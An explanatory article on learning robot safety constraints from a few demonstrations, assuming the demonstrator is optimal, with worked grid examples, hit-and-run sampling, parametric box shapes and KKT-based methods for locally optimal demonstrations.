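# Learning specifications from few demonstrations by assuming the demonstrator is optimal

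## What a specification is and why safe examples alone say little about it

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine learns to do a task from recordings of someone else doing it. Much of the work in this field uses the recordings to learn the demonstrator's goal, or the quantity the demonstrator tries to minimize while reaching it. A smaller line of work tries to learn what the demonstrator was avoiding. This is difficult because a competent demonstrator never does what is being avoided, so the recordings contain no examples of it. The usual solution is to assume that the demonstrator does the task as efficiently as the rules allow. If a more efficient way was available and the demonstrator didn't use it, some rule probably prohibited it.

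*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) worked out an early version of this idea, and its definitions are a convenient place to start.

### The demonstrator's problem and the learner's

Chou (2022), in *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control*, considers a robot arm with seven joints that has to bring a full cup to a person. The cup has to stay close to level or it spills, and the robot's hand must not come too near the person. A motion planner needs this rule as twelve numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each of the hand's three angles and three position coordinates. Hardly anyone can supply those numbers, even though anyone can say "don't spill it", which is why it helps to learn them from examples.

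The *state* x describes the system at one moment; for the arm, the seven joint angles are enough. A *control* u is a command to the motors, and the *dynamics* f give the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). A *trajectory* ξ is the sequence of states and controls from start to finish. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of an agent completing the task while obeying the rules. The *cost function* c assigns each trajectory a number that the demonstrator tries to keep low, such as the distance the joints travel. A *reward* is the negative of the cost.

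A *specification* is a rule that sorts trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable. The simplest kind is a constraint on states, which marks out an *unsafe set* A. Everything outside A is the *safe set* S, and a trajectory breaks the constraint if any of its states is in A. A can also be defined over features computed from the state. The cup's rule, for example, constrains the position and tilt of the hand, which a known function φ computes from the joint angles. Richer specifications depend on the whole trajectory, such as fetching the mug before going to the coffee machine. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses rules of this kind, which are yes-or-no properties of a complete trajectory that can't be determined from any single state.

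With these terms, what the demonstrator does is an ordinary piece of constrained optimisation, which Chou and colleagues call the forward problem. The demonstrator looks for the trajectory ξ that minimises c(ξ), subject to

- the dynamics and the limits of the motors, which the learner knows;
- the start and the goal of this particular task, which the learner also knows;
- φ(x_t, u_t) ∈ S at every moment t, where the learner does not know S.

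The learner (the program that receives the recordings) faces the inverse problem. It has to recover A from the demonstrations, the cost function, the dynamics, and the start and goal of each task. Chou and colleagues look for a constraint that many tasks share, which is useful largely because it carries over from one task to another. For example, a cup that spills when tilted thirty degrees on the way to the sofa also spills at that angle on the way to the table.

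### What obedience leaves open

If the learner ignores the cost function and knows only that the demonstrations were safe, it can conclude that every demonstrated state belongs to S, but it learns nothing about other states. The rules "everything is allowed" and "only what was shown is allowed" both fit the demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) class the second as a trivial solution in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The arm takes the quickest swing and empties the cup onto the carpet if it follows the first rule, and it cannot start from a position that nobody demonstrated if it follows the second.

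Between these extremes lies a very large number of other rules, and in a small enough world one can count them. Chou and colleagues use a grid of five by five cells with a U-shaped obstacle in it. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so before any data there are 2^25 possible unsafe sets, about 33.5 million. One safe demonstration brings the number down to 262,144, two to 4,096, three to 1,024 and four to 256. The last figure is 2^8: the four paths between them leave eight cells unvisited, and each of the eight can still go either way. The collection of rules that remain consistent with the data is called the *version space*. Here it still contains both the empty rule and the rule that bans all eight cells. (With the same four demonstrations, and the further premise that any shorter path the demonstrator passed up must have been unsafe, Chou and colleagues get from 256 down to three.)

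Additional safe demonstrations can show that more cells are safe, but no number of them can establish that a particular cell is unsafe. Real problems also have many more cells than the grid. Dividing each of the six coordinates of the cup's rule into ten steps gives a million cells, and a trajectory with a hundred recorded moments visits at most a hundred of them.

Labelled examples of unsafe behaviour would give the learner more information, and some methods use them. Spilling a cup a few times to record violations does little harm, but for a car near pedestrians or a robot handing things to a frail person, collecting violations means causing the accidents that the rule is there to prevent. Chou argues in *Safely Integrating Perception, Planning, and Control for Robust Learning-Based Robot Autonomy* that nobody should carry out unsafe behaviour just to make learning easier. The same concern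 motivates *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), which points out that even methods that train only on stored data, with no new trial and error, still rely on data from controllers that may have broken the constraint, and that such data can be hard or dangerous to collect on real machines.

### A price or a prohibition

An older approach to learning from demonstrations does not use explicit rules. *Inverse reinforcement learning* and the closely related inverse optimal control, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1964, look for a cost or reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. If the demonstrator steers round an obstacle, these methods can explain this with a large cost for being inside the obstacle. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this approach with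 *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL), which takes the reward as given and looks for the constraints.

Both problems have more than one answer. Chou notes that a cost of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal, and *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same observation about a constant reward. Learning the reward and constraint together adds to the ambiguity, since many pairs of the two account for the same behaviour. Much of the constraint-learning literature therefore assumes a known cost. Chou and colleagues also make this assumption because, once a constraint becomes a penalty, the learner can no longer tell whether the demonstrator made a movement to avoid the penalty or because it was efficient.

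A big enough penalty and a prohibition produce the same behavior on the demonstrated task, but they can produce different behavior when the task changes. Liu and colleagues give a small numerical example. Two routes lead to a goal. The shorter one earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain state, while the longer one earns 9 and avoids that state. The expert always takes the longer route. One learner concludes that the state is prohibited. Another concludes that entering it carries a penalty. Any penalty above 1 would explain the expert's choice, so suppose this learner settles on 2. Both learners now take the longer route, as the expert did. If the reward for the longer route then drops to 7, the learner with the prohibition still takes it, but the learner with the penalty switches to the shorter route, which is now worth more (10 − 2 = 8), and enters the state that the expert always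 avoided.

Chou ran a similar comparison with a square obstacle and two demonstrated paths around it. The learner that used a penalty had a considerable advantage because it was given the obstacle's location and had to find only the size of the penalty for each moment spent inside. A penalty of 0.15 reproduced both demonstrations, but with other starts and goals it produced paths that cut through the obstacle. The learner that looked for a constraint recovered the square exactly, although it used the assumption that the demonstrator was optimal.

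A penalty of 15 would have reproduced the two demonstrations just as well as 0.15 and worked in far more of the new tasks, but the demonstrations give no reason to prefer 15. They only show that the penalty is high enough to make these two detours worthwhile, and a long enough detour will outweigh any finite penalty. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves the general point that inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety where an inferred constraint can.

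Penalties still suit requirements that can be traded off, such as a passenger's dislike of hard braking, which can be weighed against arriving late. Hitting a pedestrian should not be weighed this way, and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses that case to argue that some requirements are more natural as hard constraints. A *soft constraint* falls between a penalty and a hard constraint. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) defines it as a cap on the expected total of some harmful quantity, so single trajectories may exceed the cap as long as the average stays under it.

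Prohibitions also carry over between agents, at least when they come from the environment, as a speed limit applies to both lorries and motorcycles. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took a constraint learned from a simulated walking robot and imposed it on two others, a point-like robot with a different reward and a copy of the walker with two legs disabled. Of the agents compared, only those trained under this constraint reached the expert's level. This is modest evidence, since it comes from one learned constraint in simulation, but it agrees with the two-route example.

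### What kind of prior optimality is

Researchers often call the assumption of an optimal demonstrator a prior. Chou writes of "strong optimality priors", for instance, and credits them with the small number of demonstrations that his methods need. The word is handy but slightly misleading. Bayes' rule for this problem reads

P(specification | data) ∝ P(data | specification) × P(specification).

The second factor on the right is the prior in the strict sense, a belief about which rules are likely before anyone has seen a demonstration. The optimality assumption belongs in the first factor, the *likelihood*, because it is about how demonstrators behave under given rules, not how common those rules are.

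Suppose a learner is 99% sure that the shorter of the two routes is open, and then sees the demonstrator take the longer one. If it assumes only that demonstrators obey the rules, it has no reason to think this observation is more likely with the shorter route open or closed, so it stays 99% sure. If it also assumes that demonstrators take the best permitted route, the observation has probability 0 if the shorter route is open and 1 if it is closed, so the learner becomes certain that it is closed, despite its prior. Weaker versions of this assumption, which allow for imperfect demonstrators, replace the 0 with a small positive probability, and the learner then needs several demonstrations to overcome its prior.

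Treating the observed route as equally likely whether the shortcut is open or closed, because the demonstrator merely obeys the rules, is also a modelling choice. If a learner instead assumed that the demonstrator tosses a coin to choose between permitted routes, the observed route would have probability 1/2 if the shortcut were open and 1 if it were closed. The learner's probability that the shortcut is closed would then rise from 1% to about 2%. So a learner with any definite model of how demonstrators choose can infer something from safe data. Assuming optimality gives unusually specific predictions, and the assumption is plausible for people who are good at what they do.

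The same papers also include priors over rules, separate from the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. Chou and colleagues discuss "a prior on the constraint" in a separate passage, where the learner may prefer unsafe sets that form one connected piece, or may treat certain regions as unlikely to be unsafe. Liu and colleagues describe a preference for the smallest constraint that accounts for the behaviour, which also acts as a prior. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a Bayesian formulation, searching a large pool of candidate specifications for the most probable one given the demonstrations. They derive the likelihood from the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the distribution that assumes the least beyond the stated conditions.

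Informative demonstrations tend to reduce the influence of a poor prior. But if the learner has a poor model of the demonstrator, it misinterprets each demonstration in the same way, so collecting more of them can make it more confident in the wrong rule.

*Unconstrained data*, the natural point of comparison for all these methods, is behaviour recorded without assuming that whoever produced it was optimal. It may be random or clumsy, may carry labels, and may include violations. "Unconstrained" refers to the missing assumption about the demonstrator, not to an absence of rules. For example, someone who carries a full cup twice round the kitchen without spilling has obeyed the rule against spilling just as well as someone who walks straight to the table. But the detour is not evidence that the direct path was blocked. A learner that assumes the detour was the optimal permitted path will infer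 a barrier where the floor is empty.

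## How an optimal demonstration shows what is forbidden

Suppose a room is divided into three rows and five columns, and a person can step up, down, left or right. She has to get from the bottom of the fifth column to the top, which is two steps away. She instead takes ten steps, walking left along the whole bottom row, up the first column and back along the top row.

She has now visited eleven of the fifteen cells. The other four are in the middle row, and a learner that knows only that she obeyed the rules can't tell which of them are safe, so 16 possible rules remain. Suppose the learner also knows that she takes the shortest path the rules allow. Crossing the middle row in the fifth column would have taken two steps, in the fourth column four, in the third six and in the second eight. Each of these routes is shorter than hers and, apart from its one middle cell, uses only cells she walked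 on. She would have taken one of them if its middle cell were safe, so all four middle cells must be unsafe, and a single demonstration has reduced 16 possible rules to one.

In 2018 Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm for robots, whose possible paths are far too numerous to list by hand.

### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument is short:

1. The demonstration ξ* obeys every rule, and no trajectory that obeys every rule costs less.
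2. Another trajectory ξ′ costs less than ξ*, and it obeys every rule the learner knows about: the dynamics, the limits of the motors, the start and the goal.
3. Therefore ξ′ breaks the rule that the learner doesn't know, which means that at least one of its states is in the unsafe set A.

If ξ′ also obeyed the unknown rule, it would be a permitted trajectory with lower cost than ξ*, which contradicts the assumption that ξ* is optimal. A trajectory like ξ′ is an *inferred unsafe trajectory*. It gives the learner an example of a violation that nobody had to carry out. One demonstration can supply many such examples, because every trajectory that obeys the known rules and has c(ξ) < c(ξ*) is one.

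The inference is deductive, so one demonstration is enough if the premises are true, and repetition doesn't make the conclusion more certain. If one of the premises is false, the learner can become certain of a false conclusion.

The learner has to know the cost function at least well enough to tell which of two trajectories has the lower cost, so measuring the path in feet instead of metres makes no difference. If the woman in the example took the long way for the view from the windows, she wasn't minimising distance, and the argument fails.

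The learner also has to know the dynamics, because a better trajectory is evidence of a rule only if the demonstrator could physically have followed it. Sliding sideways into a parking space would be shorter than reversing into it, so a learner that believed cars could slide sideways would conclude that some rule prohibits it. The learner also has to know every other restriction on the demonstrator except the rule it is looking for, or it will attribute the effects of a missing restriction to that rule.

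Finally, the demonstration has to be *globally* optimal, meaning that it beats every permitted trajectory, not just similar ones. Many motion planners start with a rough path and adjust it until no small change improves it. Such a planner may pass an obstacle on the left when passing on the right was shorter, and a learner that assumes this path is globally optimal will infer that something on the right is unsafe. Methods based on the KKT conditions need only local optimality. If the learner knows how much worse than the optimum a demonstration may be, it can also allow for this by inferring that a trajectory is forbidden only when it beats the demonstration by more than that margin.

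### Finding the cheaper trajectories

In the small room, the shorter crossings were easy to see. For a robot, finding a trajectory that obeys the dynamics, reaches the goal and scores better on the objective than the demonstration is itself a planning problem, and Chou and colleagues call it the most difficult part of their method. They find such trajectories with *hit-and-run sampling*, a standard way of drawing random points from a complicated region.

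The region here is in the space of trajectories. A trajectory with twenty recorded moments, each with two position coordinates and two control values, is a list of 80 numbers, and so it is one point in an 80-dimensional space. The cheaper trajectories that obey the known rules form a region in that space. The sampler explores this region as follows:

1. Start at the point that represents the demonstration.
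2. Choose a random direction.
3. Find how far one can go along that line, forwards and backwards, while the cost stays below the demonstration's and the known rules still hold.
4. Choose a random point on that stretch, record it as an inferred unsafe trajectory, and repeat from there.

In the limit, the recorded points are spread evenly over the region. The ends of the stretch are harder to find in some problems than in others. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the region is an ellipsoid, and the ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation. To keep the samples physically possible, Chou and colleagues multiply each one by a matrix that replaces its states with those its controls would produce from the start. They discard samples whose controls exceed the motor limits, and they add a large penalty to the cost for missing the goal, so that only trajectories ending very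 close to it have a low cost.

For other convex costs, a numerical search finds the ends of the interval. When the region isn't convex, a line can cross it in several separate pieces, so the sampler tries random points on the line and shortens the interval each time a point falls outside the region. This still works in the limit, but the samples take longer to spread out. The journal version of the paper, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), lists slow sampling among the method's limitations. If the dynamics leave little freedom, the region is thin and the sampler can only move in tiny steps.

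### Changing a short segment instead of the whole path

An inferred unsafe trajectory has at least one state in the unsafe set A, but the learner doesn't know which one. If the trajectory differs from the demonstration everywhere, the learner gains very little information from it.

Suppose a trajectory known to be unsafe has twelve states in twelve different cells, and the learner knows that the start and end are safe. The learner can rule out only the unsafe sets in which all ten cells in between are safe, which is one set in 2^10, or about 0.1%. If the trajectory instead differs from the demonstration in only one state, that state must be the unsafe one, because the learner knows the others are safe. This rules out every set in which that state's cell is safe, which is half of them. The first trajectory provides about 0.0014 bits of information, and the second provides 1 bit.

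Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and sample alternatives for short segments. They can do this for each segment separately as long as lowering a segment's cost always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory. This is true of costs that add up over time, such as path length or energy. It is not true when the cost is the difference between the trajectory's highest and lowest speeds, because replacing a slightly uneven segment with a perfectly steady but much slower one lowers the segment's cost but raises the trajectory's.

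The dynamics limit how short the segments can be. A point that can move in any direction can shift one position and return to its old path at the next moment. A moving car has to rejoin the path at the right place and with the right heading, which may take several moments. If every alternative that scores better on the objective therefore passes through several new states, the learner knows only that at least one of them is unsafe, not which.

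### From trajectories to certified cells

The learner now has demonstrations, in which every state is safe, and inferred unsafe trajectories, in which at least one state is unsafe. To combine them, Chou and colleagues divide the space into G cells and give each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program then looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

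- for every demonstration, the values O(z) of the cells it visits add up to 0;
- for every inferred unsafe trajectory, the values O(z) of the cells it visits add up to at least 1.

Each solution is an unsafe set that fits the data, but there may be millions of them, so the learner looks for cells that are unsafe in *every* solution. Listing all the solutions would take far too long in a large grid. Instead, for each cell z that no demonstration visited, the learner adds the condition O(z) = 0, which marks the cell as safe, and runs the solver again. If the solver finds a solution, the cell may or may not be safe. If no solution exists, every unsafe set that fits the data includes the cell, so the learner can certify it as unsafe. This takes at most one run per cell, and the runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

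Suppose that a trajectory that scores better than the demonstration passes through three unvisited cells, a, b and c. At least one of them must be unsafe, but if any one is set to safe, the violation could still lie in the other two, so the test certifies none of them as unsafe. Later, a demonstration of another task passes through a and b, which shows that both are safe. Setting c to safe would now make the sum zero, which the second condition rules out, so the test certifies c as unsafe. Safe demonstrations can't show on their own that a cell is unsafe, but they can narrow down which cells are responsible for an inferred violation.

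The same test can't certify an unvisited cell as safe, because marking an extra unvisited cell as unsafe never violates either condition, so the solver always finds a solution. The learner can certify only the cells that demonstrations visited.

The certified cells are unsafe if the premises hold and the grid lines up with the edges of the true unsafe set. If an edge runs through the middle of a cell, the learner may certify the whole cell when only part of it is unsafe. The journal version of the paper shows that, in discrete time, the certified region then extends past the true one by no more than the radius of the largest cell.

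### The five-by-five grid in full

The grid with the U-shaped obstacle is small enough for Chou and colleagues to list every path shorter than the demonstrated one instead of sampling them. The demonstrator can move diagonally as well as straight, and the cost is the length of the path. The table gives the number of unsafe sets that remain possible after each demonstration, both as a count and in bits, where n bits correspond to 2^n sets.

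| Demonstrations | Sets left, safe data only | Bits | Sets left, with inferred unsafe paths | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 25 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 18 | 11,648 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 12 | 48 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 10 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |

With safe data alone, each newly visited cell removes one bit. The four demonstrations visit seven, six, two and two new cells, which brings 25 bits down to 8. The inferred unsafe paths remove another 6.4 bits, a reduction by a factor of about 85.

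Six of the eight unvisited cells are certified unsafe, which accounts for 6 of the 6.4 bits. The three remaining sets disagree only about the other two cells. Those two cells have four possible combinations (both safe, both unsafe, or one of each in either order), and the data exclude only the one in which both are safe. Going from four combinations to three gives the remaining log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits.

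The optimality assumption added information only in the first two demonstrations, which had to take a long detour. Demonstrations three and four each divide both counts by four, so the gap between the two columns stays at 6.4 bits after the second demonstration. These later demonstrations helped by showing that certain cells were safe, as they would have done without the assumption.

The last three sets differ in whether p, q or both are unsafe, where p and q are the two open cells. To tell the sets apart, the learner would need a lower-cost path that goes through only one of these cells and whose other cells are all safe. Chou and colleagues show that no such path exists for any start and goal in this grid. Any lower-cost path that could show one of the two cells to be unsafe also goes through the other, so the learner can only find out that at least one of them is unsafe. A demonstration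 through p would show that p is safe and q is unsafe, but no demonstrator who obeys the rules will provide one, because both cells are in fact part of the U. More demonstrations with the same cost function can't help, but one with a different cost function might, since different paths would then have lower costs.

### Points, cars and hillsides

Chou and colleagues also tested the method in simulation on systems that, unlike the five-by-five grid, have physics and move more like real machines. The *single integrator* is a point that can move in any direction up to a maximum step. The *double integrator* is a point with momentum, whose controls change its velocity. *Dubins' car* moves forward at constant speed, and the driver controls only how sharply it turns. The final test used the same car on hilly ground, where it slips if the slope is too steep. The times were measured on an ordinary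 2017 laptop.

| System | Unsafe set | Demonstrations | Final error | Trajectories sampled | Sampling time | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | a U-shape | 11 | zero | 300,000 | 11.5 min | 3 min |
| Double integrator | two polygons | 5 | similar to the single integrator | 150,000 | 4.5 min | 4.5 min |
| Dubins' car | one polygon | 15 | near zero | 10,000 | 2 hours | 4 min |
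| Dubins' car on hills | slopes of 0.05 or more | 1 | zero | 10,000 | 30 min | 4 min |

These results are good, but the errors need careful interpretation. Chou and colleagues plot the errors for the first three systems without tabulating them, and the plotted ranges go up to 0.012, 0.02 and 0.04. They call the measure mean squared error, but their formula takes the square root of the summed squared errors and then divides by the number of cells. On a grid of 1,600 cells, 100 wrong cells would give an error of about 0.006, although more than 6% of the grid would be wrong. The plotted error can therefore be small even when a fair number of cells are wrong, though an error of zero means every cell is right.

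The solution with zero error comes from a version of the integer program that chooses the smoothest of all the unsafe sets that fit the data, where neighbouring cells tend to agree. This preference is a prior over rules in the strict sense, and the result depends heavily on it. (A related version gives each cell a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability.) The certified set, which doesn't depend on the smoothness preference, is much smaller than the true unsafe set. With the single integrator, for instance, the learner cannot certify the cells along the long straight edges of the U, because no shorter path between any start and goal has just one state there. So when the method recovers the U perfectly, only part of the result is proven, and the rest relies on a good guess that unsafe regions are smooth.

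For Dubins' car, some of the cells certified as unsafe are actually safe. The car moves continuously, but the program only checks its position at separate moments. If a trajectory better than the demonstration cuts through the unsafe set between two of these moments, the program has to mark a cell elsewhere on the trajectory as unsafe, and it may choose a safe one that no demonstration visited. Two blocks of cells near the obstacle were wrongly certified for reasons like this. The paper proves that such errors stay within a certain distance of the true unsafe set, but in this experiment that distance is 8.2 units and the plotted map is only about eight units across, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing. The errors are smaller in practice, and additional demonstrations remove them by passing through the wrongly certified cells.

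One demonstration was enough in the hillside example because the learner was given slope as the relevant feature. It only had to identify which of 30 intervals, covering slopes from 0 to 0.15, were unsafe, whereas a map of the ground would have had many more cells. The true limit of 0.05 also fell on a boundary between two intervals, which made exact recovery possible. One trajectory can therefore be enough, even for a car with awkward dynamics, if someone knows the right feature beforehand.

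### Replacing the grid with a shape

A grid is impractical for high-dimensional rules, such as the robot arm's six-coordinate rule about the cup, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) avoids the grid by assuming that the learner is given the kind of shape the rule has. For the cup, the shape is a six-dimensional box, so the learner has to find only its twelve limits.

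In general the unsafe set is A(θ) = {k : g(k, θ) ≤ 0}, where k is a point in the space where the rule is defined, g is a known function that describes the kind of shape, and θ is the unknown numbers that fix its size and position. As with the grid, the learner looks for a θ such that every demonstrated point is outside A(θ) and every inferred unsafe trajectory has at least one point inside it. For boxes and other shapes with flat sides, this is again an integer program. Each point on an inferred unsafe trajectory gets a yes-or-no variable that forces the point to be inside the shape when it is on, and at least one variable per trajectory must be on. The number of these variables grows with the amount of data and no longer depends on the number of cells.

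The shape also lets the learner draw conclusions about places no trajectory has visited. Suppose the unsafe set is a single interval on a line, a demonstration has visited the points 2 and 5, and some point between them must be unsafe. Then everything below 2 and everything above 5 is safe, because an interval that included, say, both 4 and 6 would also include 5, which is safe. A grid doesn't allow this inference, since each cell is independent of its neighbours. Similarly, if two opposite corners of a box are unsafe, so is everything between them, so the learner can certify that the deep interior of an obstacle is unsafe.

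To classify a point, the learner checks whether it could be safe given the demonstrations, and then whether it could be unsafe. If only one is possible, the point must have that status. If both are possible, the demonstrations don't determine its status. Another program finds the largest cube around a point in which every point has the same certified status, so that a motion planner can work with whole regions.

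When the safe set is a box, as it is for the cup, any two safe points show that everything in the box between them is safe, even if the demonstrator wasn't optimal. The optimality assumption matters for finding where the safe set ends. The demonstrations in the arm experiment were well suited to this. Without the rule, the arm would naturally have swung outside the permitted region, so the demonstrated paths went right up to the limits.

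The experiments needed few demonstrations. When the U was assumed to consist of three boxes, six of the eleven single-integrator demonstrations recovered it exactly, and sampling took 1.5 minutes instead of 11.5. For the arm, seven computer-generated demonstrations were enough to certify all of the safe region and nearly all of the unsafe region. Sampling took 12.5 minutes, and solving for the twelve limits took 1.2 seconds. For a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter with twelve state variables, two demonstrations revealed the exact limits on its three rates of rotation.

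Chou and colleagues also tested the method when its assumptions held less exactly. Using five demonstrations of the arm task that a person recorded in virtual reality, the method produced a close match with somewhat larger gaps, although it counted a trajectory as unsafe only if it was at least 10% better than the demonstration on the task's objective. In another test, a robot arm pushed a block around a table. There was no formula for the block's motion, so the sampler tried controls in a simulator, which took two hours per demonstration. The method located the unsafe region well from two demonstrations, even though neither was exactly optimal.

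For comparison, they trained a neural network on the same safe and unsafe trajectories. It was usually less accurate than their method, most clearly when the dynamics made unsafe trajectories hard to sample. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they scored the network only on points that their method could certify.

How few demonstrations the learner needs also depends on which ones it gets. In most of these experiments, Chou and colleagues chose tasks in which the rule would constrain the demonstrator's path. When they picked 35 starts and goals at random for the U-shape, the learner still recovered something close to the U, but its knowledge of the unsafe set grew more slowly than with the six chosen demonstrations, and a gap remained at the end. Many of the random paths never came near the obstacle. Such a path shows where it is safe to go, but it reveals little about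 what is forbidden because the demonstrator passed up few or no better paths.

### What the shape assumption costs

The method with shapes keeps all the premises of the grid method and also requires the true unsafe set to be of the assumed kind. This is a very strong prior, because it rules out every other kind of set before the first demonstration.

If the learner assumes the wrong shape for the unsafe set, it can certify false conclusions. Suppose the true unsafe set is L-shaped and the learner assumes it is a single box. The learner correctly infers that a point near the top of the L and another near the end of its foot are unsafe. Every box that contains both points also contains some of the safe space in the crook of the L, so the learner certifies that space as unsafe, even if the demonstrator is optimal.

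Often nobody knows how many boxes a rule needs. Chou and colleagues suggest starting with one and adding another whenever no arrangement of the current number fits the data. They proved that each box the learner finds this way at least touches the true unsafe set, but the certified regions may still be wrong until there are enough boxes. With the U, the learner was using two boxes after two demonstrations and marked some safe space as unsafe. Two boxes couldn't fit the data once the third demonstration was added, so the learner used three. This removed the error, but some of the area it had previously certified was no longer certified.

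Another test used a diagonal I-shape, which no finite number of upright boxes can reproduce exactly. The learner needed three boxes after one demonstration, five after two, and six after three and after four, and the result was a good approximation. This was the only test in which the neural network did about as well, since it isn't restricted to boxes.

Assuming too many boxes is safer than assuming too few. If the assumed number is at least the true number, everything the learner certifies is correct, although it may certify less because more arrangements fit the data. Someone has to supply this upper limit on the number of boxes. The demonstrations can't establish it, because the unsafe set may always have another part where no demonstrator has yet had a reason to go.

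## Learning from locally optimal demonstrations

The argument from better trajectories works only if demonstrations are globally optimal, and people rarely provide such demonstrations. Someone walking around a parked van picks a side and stays fairly close to the van, but doesn't check whether the other side would have been two steps shorter.

The walker's path is still *locally optimal*, because any small shift would either make it longer or scrape the van. A trajectory is locally optimal if no permitted trajectory close to it has a lower cost, even if a very different one does. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, showed how to learn constraints from such demonstrations. Their method uses equations that a locally optimal trajectory has to satisfy, rather than searching for lower-cost trajectories.

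### The KKT conditions

These equations are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. They describe a balance like that of a ball resting against a fence on a slope, where the fence pushes back exactly as hard as gravity pulls the ball downhill. Anyone who sees the ball at rest on the slope can infer that something is holding it there, even if the fence is invisible. Similarly, if small changes to a demonstration would lower its cost, some constraint must have kept the demonstrator from making them.

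Let h(ξ) = 0 stand for the known equations (the dynamics, the start and the goal), g_k(ξ) ≤ 0 for the known limits, such as those of the motors, and g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 for the unknown rule, where θ is the numbers the learner wants. The unsafe set is now where g is positive, the opposite of the sign convention used for shapes above. Each rule has a *multiplier*, which measures how hard it pushes: λ_k for the known limits, λ for the unknown rule and ν for the equations. The conditions are:

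- *Feasibility*: h(ξ) = 0, g_k(ξ) ≤ 0 and g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0. The demonstration obeys every rule.
- *Non-negative multipliers*: λ_k ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0. A fence can push the ball away but can't pull it closer.
- *Complementary slackness*: λ_k · g_k(ξ) = 0 and λ · g(ξ, θ) = 0 for each limit separately. A fence pushes only if the ball is touching it.
- *Stationarity*: ∇c(ξ) + λ_kᵀ∇g_k(ξ) + λᵀ∇g(ξ, θ) + νᵀ∇h(ξ) = 0. The pushes cancel the pull of the cost, so no small permitted change offers an immediate saving.

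A limit that the demonstration touches, so that g = 0, is *active* or *tight*.

Local optima satisfy these conditions under standard regularity assumptions, which can fail in unusual places, such as where the permitted region narrows to a sharp point. A trajectory can also satisfy the conditions without being a local optimum, just as a ball can balance on top of a hill. This does little harm here because the true rule still satisfies the conditions for every locally optimal demonstration, so the learner never discards it. The learner may also keep some wrong rules, which makes it more cautious.

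### An example with one variable

Suppose a demonstrator chooses how far to open a valve. The ideal setting is 3, and an unknown limit θ says how far the valve may be opened. She minimises (u − 3)² subject to u ≤ θ. Stationarity is then

2(u − 3) + λ = 0,

and complementary slackness is λ(u − θ) = 0.

She chooses u = 2. Stationarity gives λ = 2, and since the multiplier isn't zero, slackness requires u = θ, so the limit is exactly 2. A learner that knew only that she obeys the rules would have concluded that θ is at least 2. The multiplier is also the rate at which her cost would fall if the limit were relaxed. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.01 would lower her cost from 1 to 0.9801, a rate of about 2 per unit.

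If she chooses u = 3 instead, stationarity gives λ = 0. Slackness then holds for any θ, and feasibility implies only that θ ≥ 3. She got what she wanted, so we learn no more about the limit from her choice than from any other safe choice.

If she chooses u = 4, stationarity gives λ = −2, which violates the second condition. No upper limit can explain why someone who wanted 3 went to 4, so the learner can detect that at least one premise is false. It can't detect every false premise. If she wanted 2 and there was no limit, she would also choose 2, and a learner that assumed she wanted 3 would infer a limit that doesn't exist.

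### Turning the conditions into a mixed-integer program

The learner already has the trajectories, so it looks for values of θ and the multipliers that satisfy the KKT conditions of all the demonstrations together.

The awkward part is complementary slackness, because it multiplies two unknowns. But it only says that one of the two factors is zero, so a yes-or-no variable z can replace the product. For the valve, the learner writes

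λ ≤ Mz and θ − u ≤ M(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1,

where M is a very large number. If z is 0, the multiplier has to be 0. If z is 1, θ can't be greater than u, and feasibility says that it can't be smaller either. With u = 2, stationarity has already fixed λ at 2, so z must be 1 and θ must be 2. Linear conditions in which some variables are whole numbers make up a *mixed-integer linear program*, which standard software can solve. The same equations also help with rules about the order and timing of a task.

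A box-shaped obstacle needs more of these variables, because the robot is outside the box if it is beyond at least one face, and the face that matters at each moment is unknown. The direction each face points is known and only its position is unknown, so stationarity contains no unknown slopes. A rule with an unknown tilt or curvature is harder, because stationarity then multiplies θ by λ, and both can take any value in a range. Chou and colleagues replace each such product with a new free variable. This loosens the conditions where a demonstration touches the boundary, so the learner can no longer recover θ directly, though it can still certify individual points.

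As before, the learner certifies a point as safe or unsafe if it has that status under every θ that fits the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues prove that these certifications are correct if the assumed shape is right and the demonstrations are locally optimal. Under those conditions, the true θ fits the demonstrations, so a point's status under every fitting θ is also its true status.

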